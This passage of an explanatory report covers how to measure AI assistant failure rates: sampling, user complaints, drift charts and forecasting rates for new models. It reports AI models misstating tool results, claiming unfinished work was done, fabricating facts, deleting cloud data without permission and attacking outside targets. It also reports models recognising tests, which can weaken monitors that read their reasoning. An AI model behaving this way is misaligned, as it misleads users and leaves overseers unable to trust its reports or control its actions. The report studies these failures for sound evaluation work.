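| Requests blocked before the model answered | Too low for the model by itself; about right for what users see |

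If the analyst knows what share of responses is missing from the logs, they can estimate how much the missing responses could change the failure rate. If 10% of the fund's responses were missing and the rest had a failure rate of 3.2%, the overall rate would be 3.0% if the missing responses failed 1% of the time and 3.9% if they failed 10% of the time.

### Why hallucinations are hard to grade from a transcript

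A pension fund member asks when she can retire on a full pension, and the assistant says 65. This is correct only for people who joined the fund after a certain year. If she never mentioned when she joined, the grader can't tell whether the answer is false. A specialist who checks it against the general rules will probably pass it.

The fund could give its specialist access to the member's record, if privacy rules allow, and to the documents that the assistant retrieved that day. Otherwise the grading form needs a "cannot tell" option. If 3.2% of responses are clearly false and the specialist cannot judge another 5%, the true share of false responses could be from 3.2% to 8.2%.

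Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic had a similar difficulty. They could grade a conversation's potential to distort a user's beliefs, but a single transcript rarely shows what the user did next. To identify actual distortion, they looked for signs such as regret or an action based on a false belief. They consider their estimates of actual distortion a likely lower bound, because users who follow bad advice may never notice, or may never return to say so.

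Developers can also read the model's private reasoning, but this reveals only some errors. OpenAI found "Fabricated Facts" in 0.32% of GPT-5.4's production responses, meaning that the answer presented something as true even though the model's reasoning indicated that it wasn't. This category leaves out false claims that the reasoning also treats as true, so 0.32% is not a hallucination rate. When OpenAI checked facts in GPT-5-thinking's answers in 2025, it found major errors in about 4.8% of responses, though the model and the method were different.

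### How often users are in distress

In October 2025, OpenAI published estimates of how often ChatGPT conversations show signs of three kinds of distress or dependence:

| Possible signs of | Share of weekly users | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Suicidal planning, thoughts or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

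ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users around that time, so 0.15% is about 1.2 million people a week. For suicide, the figure for users counts only explicit signs of planning or intent, but the figure for messages also includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts. Some people appear in more than one row, so the rows can't be added together.

OpenAI calls these estimates initial and warns that they may change materially as its definitions and methods improve. It accepts some false positives, which inflate the estimates, to find more of the real cases. Any real cases it still misses lower the estimates.

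These percentages describe users' situations, not the model's failures. The model can answer a message about suicide well, and an analyst who used 0.05% as the rate of harmful output would count every such answer as a failure. The figures are more useful as a measure of exposure, the number of occasions on which the model could respond badly.

Dividing a later failure rate by this exposure is unreliable. Williams and colleagues found that 32.1 in 100,000 of GPT-5.4's responses encouraged unhealthy dependence, and OpenAI had earlier estimated that 30 in 100,000 messages showed heightened attachment. Dividing the first figure by the second gives a failure rate of 107%, because the measurements come from different months, models and definitions, and a model can encourage dependence in a user who has shown no sign of it. The fund should have the same grader record both the situation and the failure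 in a single sample.

### Production failure rates published in 2026

The most complete published set of production rates appears to be the one for OpenAI's GPT-5 series, which covers 20 kinds of misbehavior. The GPT-5.4 figures come from about 700,000 conversations in March 2026. A GPT-5 model graded the conversations, and for the categories that involve deception it could also see the reasoning of the model being graded.

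| Responses per 100,000 that the grader marked | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Fabricated facts, by the narrow definition above | 268 | 322 |
| Claimed to have finished a task without doing so | 256 | 259 |
| Presented uncertain information as certain | 244 | 247 |
| Misstated or invented a tool's results | 65 | 207 |
| Disallowed sexual content | 89 | 110 |
| Harassment | 56 | 63 |
| Reinforced delusional or manic beliefs | 3.5 | 5.2 |
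| Unsafe help with self-harm or suicide | 5.0 | 3.7 |

These are raw grader counts, so false alarms could make up much of the rarest categories. The team also made a clerical error, recording GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts as 74 instead of 267.7. This made their forecasting method look better than it was until they corrected the figure during the analysis.

Such a sample can also reveal failure modes missing from an FMEA. The team assumed it would notice any new kind of misbehavior that appeared in the 700,000 conversations at least ten times. Misbehavior with a rate of 0.003% would appear about 20 times on average, and almost certainly at least ten. The audit of GPT-5.4 found nothing new, which is evidence against new kinds of misbehavior that common, but not against rarer ones.

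Anthropic's figures are per conversation. Sharma and colleagues found severe potential to distort a user's view of reality in 0.076% of conversations, for example because Claude confirmed a delusion or supplied fabricated information. They found signs of actual distortion in 0.048%, with a 95% interval of 0.045% to 0.052%. The interval is narrow because the sample is very large, but it doesn't account for cases the screener missed or cases that left no trace in the transcript. Risk also varied by subject, with moderate or severe potential for some kind of distortion in about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle but less than 1% of those on software development. An operator whose users mostly write code therefore couldn't apply its overall rate to a relationship-advice product.

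### Detecting drift

A rate measured in March may be wrong by June, because users change what they ask and operators change the system. The fund should therefore grade a new sample every week and plot the results on a control chart, which shows how far the rate would vary by chance alone. With an established rate p and n graded responses a week, the usual limits are

p ± 3 × √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

For a rate of 3.2% and a sample of 1,000 responses, the control limits are 1.5% and 4.9%. If the fund's rate doubled to 6.4%, the chart would have about a 98% chance of showing the increase in the first week. If only the Spanish rate doubled, the chance would be about 10% a week, because Spanish is a small share of the traffic. Spanish therefore needs its own chart, based on extra sampled Spanish responses.

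The analyst can also work out in advance how many responses are needed to detect a doubling. To have an 80% chance of detecting it between two periods, at the usual 5% significance level, the analyst needs about

n = 7.85 × [p × (1 − p) + 2p × (1 − 2p)] ÷ p²

graded responses in each period. For rare failures this is close to 24 ÷ p.

| Rate before it doubles | Responses needed in each period | Days of the invented fund's traffic |
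|---|---|---|
| 3.2% | 700 | less than 1 |
| 0.1% | 23,500 | 1.2 |
| 0.0012%, the fund's estimate for harmful output | 2 million | 98 |

The fund can easily detect a doubling in false information. To detect a doubling in harmful output, it would have to grade every response for more than six months, so it would do better to sample risky requests heavily and track how common those requests are.

Pinterest compares averages over seven-day windows. Dobi and colleagues calculate that the smallest relative change they can reliably detect is about 0.76 × h ÷ p, where h is the margin of error on one day's estimate. With 10,000 to 100,000 labels a day, Pinterest can detect changes as small as 5% to 6.5%. If the fund graded 200 responses a day, h would be 2.4 points, and the smallest rise it could reliably detect would be about 58%.

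All these calculations account only for sampling variation, so they understate the uncertainty. In the GPT-5 series, misbehavior rates typically varied more from week to week within one model than between successive models, though system prompt changes may explain some of this. At Pinterest, shifts in topic and inconsistent labelling often cause more day-to-day variation than sampling does.

Accounting for extra variation can change a conclusion, as it did when Pan and colleagues analysed how often Waymo's self-driving test cars left autonomous mode per mile. The monthly counts had about twice the variance that chance alone would predict, so the team multiplied the standard error by √2.03. An apparent improvement was then no longer distinguishable from zero. If the fund's weekly counts also had twice the expected variance, its control limits would widen to about 0.8% and 5.6%.

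The grader can drift as well. If a vendor updates the grading model, the measured rate may jump even though the assistant hasn't changed. Pinterest uses a fixed version of its labelling model where it can, regularly retests it on examples that experts have labelled, and sends a random part of each day's sample to human reviewers. After an alert, Pinterest relabels the same posts and has experts check the ones that affect the estimate most before it accepts that the rate has risen. The fund could retest its grader on a few hundred old responses that its specialist has graded.

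## What user reports and complaints can and cannot show

The pension fund receives about eight complaints a day about false information from the assistant, and it has confirmed that each of these answers was false. That is 0.04% of the assistant's 20,000 daily responses. The rate estimated from graded log samples is 3.2%, or about 640 false responses a day, so an analyst who treated the complaint rate as the failure rate would underestimate it by a factor of 80.

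### The reporting ratio

The reporting ratio is the share of actual failures that users report. For the fund it is 8 ÷ 640, or 1.25%. A false answer becomes a recorded complaint only if the user notices the error, cares enough to act, finds somewhere to report it and sends the report, and the operator then files it under the right failure:

reporting ratio = P(notices) × P(cares) × P(finds the channel) × P(reports) × P(operator files it correctly)

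Each probability covers only the cases that got through the earlier steps, so the formula doesn't require the steps to be independent. The fund's 1.25% could arise like this:

| Step in the invented example | Chance | False responses left, per day |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant gives a false answer | – | 640 |
| The member notices | 25% | 160 |
| The member cares enough to act | 50% | 80 |
| The member finds the complaint form | 50% | 40 |
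| The member sends it | 25% | 10 |
| The fund files it under "gives false information" | 80% | 8 |

Each step loses at most three-quarters of the cases, but together the steps lose almost 99%. Perfect filing would raise the count only from eight to ten.

Users also complain about correct answers, for example because a pension is smaller than they had hoped. If 1 in 2,000 of the fund's 19,360 correct answers led to such a complaint, the fund would receive about ten mistaken complaints a day, more than the genuine ones. The fund therefore has to check each complaint before counting it.

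The ratio is only as precise as the failure rate used to calculate it. With the best of the earlier intervals, 3.2% plus or minus 1.1 percentage points, the ratio could be from about 0.9% to 1.9%.

### Noticing a false answer

Users often fail at the first step, noticing the error, because a hallucinated answer is usually as fluent as a true one. Unlike a broken web page, a wrong retirement age shows no visible sign of error. The people who ask are also often the least able to check the answer, since someone who already knew the rule would have less reason to ask. Some will discover the mistake only when their first payment arrives months later. They may then complain to the payments office, which has no record of their conversation with the model.

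There seems to be no good measurement of how often users detect false answers in everyday use. Surveys can more easily measure whether people know that chatbots hallucinate. Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2026), in *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks*, showed 960 US adults scenarios about a fictional chatbot and found wide awareness of hallucination. But the scenarios told people what had gone wrong, which a real chatbot's answers don't do. In one, the chatbot "cites a nonexistent local law" about moving a fence. In another, it claims that no African country starts with K, and the researchers added a note that this is wrong because of Kenya.

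User behavior gives some indirect evidence. *Understanding Usage and Engagement in AI-Powered Scientific Research Tools* (2026) describes the use of Asta, a set of tools that find papers and write reports on them. The paper gives a return rate of 62.3% for reports that a model judge rated as high quality and 54.7% for those rated as low quality. A low-quality report isn't necessarily false, and people return to a tool for many reasons. Still, the small gap suggests that many users either don't notice a poor report or don't mind it.

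Harmful output may go unreported because the user likes it. Sharma and colleagues found that, among conversations Claude users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential to distort a user's beliefs, values or actions had a higher thumbs-up rate than average. A user whose delusion the model has confirmed is unlikely to complain. Someone who asks for disallowed content and gets it has no reason to complain either, and anyone harmed by it may never have seen the conversation.

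### Using the feedback button

There is more evidence on how often people press feedback buttons. In *Reading Between the Lines*, Nam, Salawa and Chandra (2025) analysed nine weeks of logs from 372 Google developers who used an internal coding assistant. The developers gave a thumbs up or down to about 200 of roughly 36,000 turns, or 0.6%. Asta's users rated fewer than 2% of reports. These figures are shares of all output, not of failures, so neither is a reporting ratio.

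The Google logs allow a rough estimate of how often people who have already formed an opinion also rate the answer. A language model classified about 8% of turns, or some 2,900, as containing positive or negative sentiment about the previous answer, such as thanks for a fix or a complaint that the code didn't work. Only 32 of those turns, about 1%, also had a thumbs rating that the researchers could compare with the sentiment. Developers can often find an error by running the code, so they probably notice more mistakes than pension members do, but few of them reported the mistakes they noticed.

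Those written reactions are more plentiful than button presses. Negative messages made up about 7% of all turns, and when two of the researchers checked a sample of 50, they agreed with the model's label on 85%. The fund could search its own logs for replies like "that's not what my statement says", but it couldn't use the share of negative replies as a failure rate because, as Nam and colleagues point out, a user may be frustrated by a correct answer or satisfied with a subtly wrong one. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) also considers badly written prompts and refusals as causes of negative replies.

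### Why a share of complaints is not a failure rate

Users also complain in public. In *Towards Trustworthy AI*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2025) gathered Reddit discussions of seven chatbots from November 2022 to June 2025, keeping 4,438 posts and 48,797 comments after filtering. A language model extracted the problems that users described and sorted them into seven categories from a US government risk framework. On average, 61.3% of each chatbot's reported problems fell under "Valid and Reliable", which covers factual errors but also inconsistent or poor performance.

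Of the chatbot problems people reported on Reddit, 61.3% were about reliability. This share doesn't measure how often the chatbots failed, because it is calculated only from reports of problems. It could stay the same even if every chatbot became ten times as reliable and ten times as safe.

Raw complaint counts don't show how often a model fails either. ChatGPT received 8,561 of the 18,863 reliability reports, by far the most of any product the researchers mention, yet reliability made up a slightly smaller share of its complaints than expected. ChatGPT probably has so many reports because it has so many users. The researchers also collected top-ranking posts, so a problem had to interest other Reddit users to be included. Using a model to sort the reports added another source of error, since its category matched the human label in 87% of 200 test cases.

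Complaints can also misrepresent which failures are most common. Suppose that 120 of the fund's 640 false answers contain an obvious mistake, such as a payment date that has already passed, and 520 contain a plausible but wrong rule. If members report 5% of the obvious mistakes and 0.4% of the plausible ones, the fund receives six complaints about the first kind and two about the second. Obvious mistakes then make up 75% of complaints but only 19% of failures. A fund that set its priorities by complaints would work on the obvious mistakes first.

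Public incident databases are even more selective. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (Li, Bickersteth and colleagues, 2025) classified 499 incidents from two databases of submitted reports. Hallucination appeared in 56 (11%) and malicious use in 198 (40%). These shares don't show that malicious use is more common. The researchers warn that sensational and familiar subjects such as deepfake impersonation may be over-reported, while companies have little incentive to publish problems they find themselves. The databases also record single events, so harm that builds up slowly rarely appears.

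Nearly all the hallucination incidents that the team linked to human rights and civil liberties involved false information presented in court. Courts are unusual because opposing lawyers and judges check citations and often publish what they find, while a wrong pension estimate gets no such scrutiny. Most of the 499 incidents harmed people who had not used the system and so could not have pressed a feedback button.

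### What drug safety can teach

Medicines regulators have long relied on voluntary reports of side effects, and researchers have measured how many cases go unreported. *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* (Hazell and Shakir, 2006) reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries, each of which compared the reactions found through intensive data collection with those that reached a reporting system. In the median estimate, 94% of the reactions went unreported, and the middle half of the estimates fell between 82% and 98%.

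Serious drug reactions often went unreported. In 19 studies of specific serious reactions to specific drugs, the median under-reporting rate was 85%. In five general-practice studies, under-reporting was lower for serious reactions (80%) than for all reactions (95%), but in five hospital studies the rate for serious reactions was 95%. The fund therefore shouldn't assume it would hear about its worst errors.

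In medicine too, not knowing where to report a problem is an obstacle. *Factors affecting patient reporting of adverse drug reactions*, by Al Dweik, Stacey and colleagues, reviews why patients do or don't report. According to The Pharmaceutical Journal's *Patients lack knowledge on how to report adverse drug reactions*, many patients didn't know that reporting systems existed or were confused about how they worked. Health care professionals also under-report. *Factors Associated with Underreporting of Adverse Drug Reactions by Health Care Professionals*, by García-Abeijon, Costa and colleagues (2023), cites an earlier review that strongly linked under-reporting to professionals' knowledge and attitudes.

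The percentages themselves don't carry over to language models. This table applies the drug-safety ratios to the fund's eight daily complaints:

| Drug-safety estimate | Share reported | False answers a day that eight complaints would imply |
|---|---|---|
| Lower quartile of under-reporting (82%) | 18% | 44 |
| Median (94%) | 6% | 133 |
| Upper quartile (98%) | 2% | 400 |

The estimates differ ninefold, and all of them are below the fund's 640. A patient usually feels a side effect, even if nobody connects it to the drug, whereas a false answer causes no symptom. But pressing a button takes less effort than writing to a regulator, so another assistant might have a higher reporting ratio than most drugs. The drug researchers' method still applies, because the fund also needs an independent count of failures to know what share its complaints represent.

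### When complaints double

The expected number of genuine complaints is

complaints = responses × failure rate × reporting ratio

If complaints rise from 8 to 16 a day, any of the three factors could have changed:

| Invented explanation | Responses a day | Failure rate | Reporting ratio | Complaints a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the rise | 20,000 | 3.2% | 1.25% | 8 |
| The assistant gets worse | 20,000 | 6.4% | 1.25% | 16 |
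| Traffic doubles | 40,000 | 3.2% | 1.25% | 16 |
| A newspaper story makes members check answers | 20,000 | 3.2% | 2.5% | 16 |
| The fund adds a report button and improves the assistant | 20,000 | 1.6% | 5% | 16 |

The newspaper story raises the chance of noticing an error from 25% to 50%. With the button, everyone finds the channel and the share who then send a report doubles, which quadruples the ratio. In the last row, complaints double even though the assistant makes half as many mistakes.

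Complaints can also fall when the error rate has not. Members who come to trust the assistant may stop checking its answers, and a new model may make errors that are harder to spot.

Sharma and colleagues found that, in feedback from Claude users, the share of rated conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion appeared to rise between late 2024 and late 2025, especially after May 2025. New Claude models came out at about that time, but the researchers don't attribute the rise to them, partly because the kinds of users who give feedback may have changed.

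The fund can rule out a change in traffic by dividing complaints by responses. It can separate the other explanations by comparing log samples from before and after the rise, and by checking whether complaints about unrelated matters, such as slow pages, rose too. A new button would probably increase those complaints as well, while a worse model would not.

### New failure modes, hard tests and a lower bound

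One verified complaint is enough to add a row to the FMEA worksheet. In the Reddit data, for example, a user reported that ChatGPT suggested turning off a browser security protection across a whole website without mentioning the danger. A team that listed only false statements and offensive language might not have thought of that failure.

Complaints also supply difficult test prompts. OpenAI builds its factuality test from conversations that users of earlier models had flagged as containing factual errors. GPT-5.5 improved on this test far more when measured per claim than per response, because it made more claims in each answer. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI also measured whether the model repeats the specific error that the user flagged, and found it significantly less likely to do so than GPT-5.6 Sol.

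The second measure should be less sensitive to answer length, and it is easier to grade because the grader knows which error to look for. But a model could avoid the old error and make a new one, so OpenAI's first measure, which counts any error in the response, is still necessary. Neither measure covers the kinds of errors that users never notice. The fund's eight complaints a day would provide about 240 such test prompts a month, which the fund should keep separate from the sample it uses to estimate its failure rate.

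Verified complaints set a lower bound on the number of failures if the fund removes duplicates. For false information, a bound of eight answers in a day is too low to be useful, but a bound on a rare failure can expose a bad estimate. The red-team calculation predicted 88 harmful outputs a year. If a year's complaints included 150 verified harmful outputs, that prediction would almost certainly be too low, whatever the reporting ratio.

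An absence of complaints is much weaker evidence. If the reporting ratio for some failure were 1.25%, the chance of no complaints after N failures would be (1 − 0.0125)^N. That chance is still about 5% when N is 240, so the fund could have more than 200 such failures in a month and receive no complaints.

### Capture-recapture

Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking one catch, releasing it and taking a second. If a tenth of the second catch carries marks, the first catch was probably about a tenth of all the fish. The same method, called capture-recapture, can estimate how many failures are missing from two incomplete lists:

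total failures ≈ (failures on list A × failures on list B) ÷ failures on both lists

Suppose the fund has 240 verified complaints from one month, and its telephone staff separately recorded 320 false answers that callers mentioned. If four answers are on both lists, the estimated total for the month is 240 × 320 ÷ 4, or 19,200, which matches the 640 a day from the logs. But an overlap of only four makes the estimate imprecise, with a 95% interval of roughly 7,500 to 70,000 from chance alone.

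The larger problem is that the formula assumes that being on one list doesn't affect a failure's chance of being on the other. Complaints and phone calls break this assumption because both depend on a member noticing the error. In the example, members notice only 4,800 of the month's 19,200 false answers. If both lists were otherwise independent samples of those 4,800, the expected overlap would be 240 × 320 ÷ 4,800, or 16, and the formula would give 4,800, missing the 14,400 errors that members didn't notice.

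Dependence can also push the estimate up. If members who send the form rarely call, the overlap shrinks, and an overlap of one would give an estimate of 76,800. The fund can't tell from the two lists alone whether the estimate is too high or too low. A random sample of logs would be independent of the complaints, but the analyst could estimate the failure rate directly from that sample, without using the complaints. The two lists are more useful for raising the lower bound. With an overlap of 16, they contain 544 different false answers, compared with 240 from complaints alone.

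## Whether a rate carries over to a new model version or deployment

The 3.2% failure rate in the invented pension example is for one assistant during one month. Suppose the vendor announces that it will retire the underlying model in eight weeks. The analyst has a good estimate of the failure rate for a system that members will soon stop using, and needs one for its replacement before any member has tried it.

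A failure rate depends on the mix of requests, D, and on each prompt's chance of failure, q. It can go out of date because either one changes:

| Situation | Mix of requests, D | Chance of failure, q | Invented example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same deployment, new model | Much the same at first | Changes | The vendor replaces the fund's model |
| Same model, new deployment | Changes | Usually changes too, because instructions, documents and tools differ | A second pension fund adopts the assistant |
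| Same model and deployment, later date | Drifts | Stays the same unless someone alters the system | Members ask more about tax in spring |

### Replaying old conversations with a new model

When only the model changes, the operator already has the right prompts in its logs, and deployment simulation uses them. Williams and colleagues pick user messages at random from the old model's conversations and delete everything after each one. The candidate model writes the next response, and a grader checks it for each kind of failure. The forecast for each kind is the share of responses that the grader marks as having it. Once the new model is in use, the team applies the same grader to real conversations and compares the observed rate with the forecast.

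This method changes q while holding D fixed. It covers one response at a time, so it can't show how users would react to the new model's answers. In the team's early experiments, simulating several turns didn't meaningfully improve the estimates.

The OpenAI researchers analyzed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations with four models, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4. They tracked 20 categories, 11 of disallowed or emotionally harmful content and 9 of misaligned behavior, mostly deception. They used the filtered traffic described earlier, so the results may not hold for business customers or the API.

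For GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, the team made its forecasts retrospectively. For GPT-5.4, it registered predictions on March 6, 2026, before the model's release. It then improved the simulation and registered new predictions on April 20, one day before anyone on the team looked at the production results. The team scored these later predictions, which it made after the release but before seeing the results.

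### How close the forecasts came

Across 60 category-model pairs, forecast and actual rates correlated at 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, and most forecasts were within a factor of two to five of the actual rate.

The correlation is less impressive than it sounds because GPT-5.4's actual rates ranged from about 2 to over 300 cases per 100,000 responses, so any forecast that puts the common and rare categories in roughly the right order will correlate well. Using the published rates for GPT-5.4 alone, the correlation is 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for assuming that GPT-5.2's rates would continue. The typical error is about a factor of 1.5 for both. The simulation came within a factor of two of the actual rate in 15 of the 20 categories, and the old rates did so in 13.

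The team's own test led to the same conclusion. It scored each forecast by how surprising it made the actual counts, and the simulation did no better overall than the old rates. It had the better score in 11 of the 20 categories, but some of its misses were large:

| Responses per 100,000 | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstated or invented a tool's results | 65 | 198 | 207 |
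| Asked for needless confirmation | 45 | 23 | 18 |
| Harassment | 56 | 37 | 63 |
| Encouraged unhealthy dependence | 13 | 11 | 32 |
| Fabricated facts | 268 | 127 | 322 |
| "Calculator hacking" | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

In calculator hacking, the model uses its browser tool to do arithmetic while behaving as though it had searched the web. The forecast implied that this behavior would almost disappear, but its rate more than tripled, reaching 21 times the forecast.

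Simulation is most useful when a rate changes a lot. It predicted the new rate better than the old rate did in eight of the 11 categories whose rates changed by at least a factor of 1.5, but in only three of the other nine. When a rate has barely changed, the old rate is already close to the new one, so a forecast with its own errors can't easily improve on it.

The 92% and 54% scores reported earlier for predicting the direction of large changes are based on 13 cases. The simulation predicted 12 correctly, and challenging prompts predicted 7. Three of the challenging prompts' six misses were ties, because that test recorded no extremist content from any of the models. Without those three cases, the simulation would score 9 out of 10 and challenging prompts 7 out of 10. The simulation is probably better at predicting direction, but 13 cases are too few to establish by how much.

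The pension fund also has reason to be cautious because none of the 20 categories covers ordinary hallucination. For the closest category, "Fabricated facts", the simulation predicted that the rate would halve, but it rose by a fifth.

### Environment error and prompt error

A forecast can go wrong because the old prompts differ from the ones users send later, or because the replay doesn't reproduce the conditions in which the model really runs. Williams and colleagues separated the two by also replaying GPT-5.4 on its own conversations. With "5.4 on 5.2" for GPT-5.4's replayed rate on GPT-5.2's conversations, the error splits exactly:

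forecast ÷ actual rate = (5.4 on 5.2 ÷ 5.4 on 5.4) × (5.4 on 5.4 ÷ actual rate)

The first bracket compares two sets of prompts under the same conditions, so it measures the prompt error. The second compares a replay with real use of the same model, so it measures the environment error. If the brackets were 0.8 and 0.5, the forecast would be 40% of the actual rate. If they were 2 and 0.5, the errors would cancel and the forecast would match the actual rate by luck.

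The environment caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect replay, the largest error for GPT-5.4 would have been a factor of about 2.5. The team suspects that its replay used different sampling software from ChatGPT, a problem it has since fixed. This is fairly good news for operators, who can correct faulty software even though they can't know in advance what users will ask.

An operator can measure the environment error before switching models, by replaying the current model on its own logs. Suppose the pension fund does this and gets a rate of 2.4%, although graded logs show 3.2%. The replay of the new model gives 1.8%. Comparing 1.8% with 3.2% would exaggerate the improvement, because the replay understates both models. If it understates them in the same proportion, the forecast is

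3.2% × (1.8 ÷ 2.4) = 2.4%

For harassment, the simulated rate barely changed between GPT-5.2 (37.6 per 100,000) and GPT-5.4 (36.5). Comparing GPT-5.4's simulated rate with GPT-5.2's actual rate of 56.0 would wrongly suggest that the simulation predicted a large drop. Scaling GPT-5.2's actual rate by the ratio of the two simulated rates gives a forecast of 54 for GPT-5.4, which is much closer than 36.5 to its actual rate of 63.4. But across the nine categories with published figures for both simulated rates, scaling improves four of the GPT-5.4 forecasts, worsens four and leaves one the same.

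### Forecasts in later system cards

OpenAI has since made this comparison standard. For the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), it replayed GPT-5.5 conversations with both GPT-5.5 and the new flagship, GPT-5.6 Sol. It predicted that Sol would produce about as much disallowed content overall as GPT-5.5, with sexual content rising from 0.05% to 0.07% of responses and poor responses on mental health falling from 0.03% to 0.02%. The replay had also improved. When OpenAI compared GPT-5.5's replay with its production traffic, the median error was a factor of 1.2.

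Only these two changes were statistically significant, but OpenAI used a lenient 10% threshold and didn't correct for testing many categories. At that threshold, on average one in ten unchanged categories would look significant by chance.

The same document shows how a change in measurement can look like a change in the model. In it, OpenAI estimates that Sol would break the harassment policy in 8.6 of every 100,000 responses. Three months earlier, it estimated 56 per 100,000 for GPT-5.5. Yet when OpenAI simulated the two models side by side, it found no significant change in harassment, so most of the sixfold drop must come from the new measuring procedure. OpenAI says its procedure changed too much for it to fairly check its GPT-5.5 forecasts against what happened.

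In a review of the GPT-5.6 system card, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz welcomed the move towards rates from production traffic but objected that changes in method make many results incompatible with earlier ones. No outside team seems to have replicated the forecasting study, and an exact replication would need OpenAI's private logs.

Replaying is harder for agents, models that act through tools, because the candidate could delete real files or send real messages during the test. Williams and colleagues had another language model imitate the tools' replies. They gave it the original conversation, a copy of the code as it stood at the time, records of past tool replies and read-only access to network services. A judge then compared a real run with a simulated one and tried to pick the real one. The judge chose the simulated run 11.6% of the time when the simulator had none of these resources and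 49.5% of the time when it had all of them, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI replayed 54,218 of its employees' coding tasks. A monitor flagged serious misbehavior, such as deleting cloud data without permission, in 34 of Astra's runs (0.063%) and 73 of Sol's (0.135%). The difference is unlikely to be due to chance, but it may be due to the monitor, which judged misbehavior from the model's written reasoning. In other tests, OpenAI found that Astra's reasoning reveals less about its misbehavior than Sol's did. If the monitor missed a larger share of Astra's misbehavior, the true improvement is smaller than these rates suggest. Mowshowitz had already criticized OpenAI for judging Sol by its reasoning, arguing that this favors models that hide their intentions.

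### When the model recognises a test

A rate from a test may also fail to carry over because the model behaves differently when it knows that it is being tested. Williams and colleagues measured this evaluation awareness in GPT-5.2:

| Share of conversations or test runs | Production | Traditional tests |
|---|---|---|
| A second copy of the model classifies it as a test | 5.4% | 98.9% to 100% |
| The model's reasoning mentions an alignment test | 0.018% | 1.2% to 26.8%, in alignment tests |
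| The model reasons about how someone will grade or monitor it | 0.12% | 0.84% to 76.0% |

Replayed conversations were within a factor of 2.6 of production on all three measures. The traditional tests were recognizable from their format, such as exam-style questions or requests for a file named "solution.py". Most of the production conversations that the detector misclassified as tests seemed to involve homework or users trying out the model.

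A model that recognises a test doesn't necessarily change its answers. But automated monitors more often flagged this awareness as having affected the model's decisions in alignment tests than in replays.

The problem has grown with Astra. Its reasoning showed awareness of a test in 9.6% of the replayed coding tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original traffic. A simple calculation suggests how much this could matter. If Astra behaved well in every task where it suspected a test, but would otherwise have failed in those tasks as often as in the rest, its true rate would be

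0.063% ÷ (1 − 0.096) ≈ 0.070%

That correction is small, but it would be larger if the model's suspicion of being tested was highest in the riskiest tasks, or if it often detected a test without its output showing this. When OpenAI excluded tasks in which either model's output expressed suspicion, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol.

Tests that look more artificial give weaker evidence. Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception, found that Astra voiced suspicion that it was being tested in 41% to 51% of its runs, depending on how long the model reasoned. Apollo therefore doesn't regard the low rate of misbehavior in those runs as substantial evidence about the model's alignment.

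When Williams and colleagues presented their study on an online forum, a reader asked what makes a model suspect that a replayed conversation is a test. One reply named tool errors and other surprises, such as a file that has changed since the model last read it. The pension fund should therefore replay members' real messages, with working search results and the full system prompt, rather than use tidy questions written by staff, which are more likely to look like a test.

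### Borrowing prompts from another product

An operator launching a new product has no logs to replay. Williams and colleagues tested whether public conversations could be used instead by replaying 100,000 conversations from WildChat with each of three GPT-5-series models. WildChat contains conversations from 2023 and 2024 between older ChatGPT models and volunteers who received free access to them.

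The resulting forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private traffic. They correctly predicted which of two models would have the lower rate in 63.9% of cases, where guessing would give 50%. For the misalignment categories, the average error grew from 2.5 to 3.1 when the grader couldn't see the model's private reasoning, though that difference may be due to chance. Outside auditors usually can't see that reasoning.

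This is surprisingly good for prompts that were two or three years old. If the fund's estimate of 3.2% had an error factor of 2.44, the true rate would be between 1.3% and 7.8%, a range that may still be narrow enough to tell a common failure from a rare one. But the test was favourable, because both sets of prompts came from people chatting with ChatGPT. Pension questions that depend on the fund's own documents differ from WildChat much more than current ChatGPT traffic does.

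Operators can also test an assistant on simulated customers. *Screen Before You Serve* (Alcobaça, Rossell and colleagues, 2026) describes how the Brazilian bank Nubank tests its card-support assistant with a language model that plays the customer and another component that imitates the bank's systems. Across four versions of the assistant, failure scores with simulated and real customers had a correlation of 0.74. With only four versions, unrelated scores would show a correlation at least that strong, in either direction, about a quarter of the time.

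The simulation correctly identified the best and worst versions, whereas a simpler simulator, in which one language model improvised the customers from a prompt, rated the best version as the worst. The simulation's rates were less reliable. In the largest mismatch, the simulated failure score was 0.556 and the real one was 0.437. The simulated customers also wrote too much. Only 22% of them used 50 words or fewer in total, compared with 89% of real customers. Simulated customers are therefore better for choosing between versions than for estimating an occurrence rate.

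### How instructions, documents and tools change the rate

Two deployments of the same model with similar users can have very different rates because their operators configure the model differently. Strict output rules and web search both had large effects in the tests described earlier, and instructions about when to ask for permission can matter just as much.

In OpenAI's tests of Astra and its predecessors, agents worked in simulated email, sales and project-management software. The company ran the tests with and without a policy, included in the agent's instructions, on when to ask for the user's approval:

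| Tasks with an unintended harmful outcome | Without the policy | With the policy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 19.7% | 7.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 13.5% | 5.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 18.8% | 8.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3.4% | 3.0% |

The tasks were deliberately difficult, so these aren't production rates. The policy cut Sol's rate by more than half but Astra's by only about a tenth, so an operator can't assume an instruction will have the same effect on another model either. An operator who measured the reduction on Sol and expected the same proportional reduction on Astra would predict a rate of about 1.4% instead of 3.0%.

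A single sentence in the instructions can change the rate even more. The UK's AI Security Institute gave Astra simulated hacking exercises in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they more explicitly ruled out internet access.

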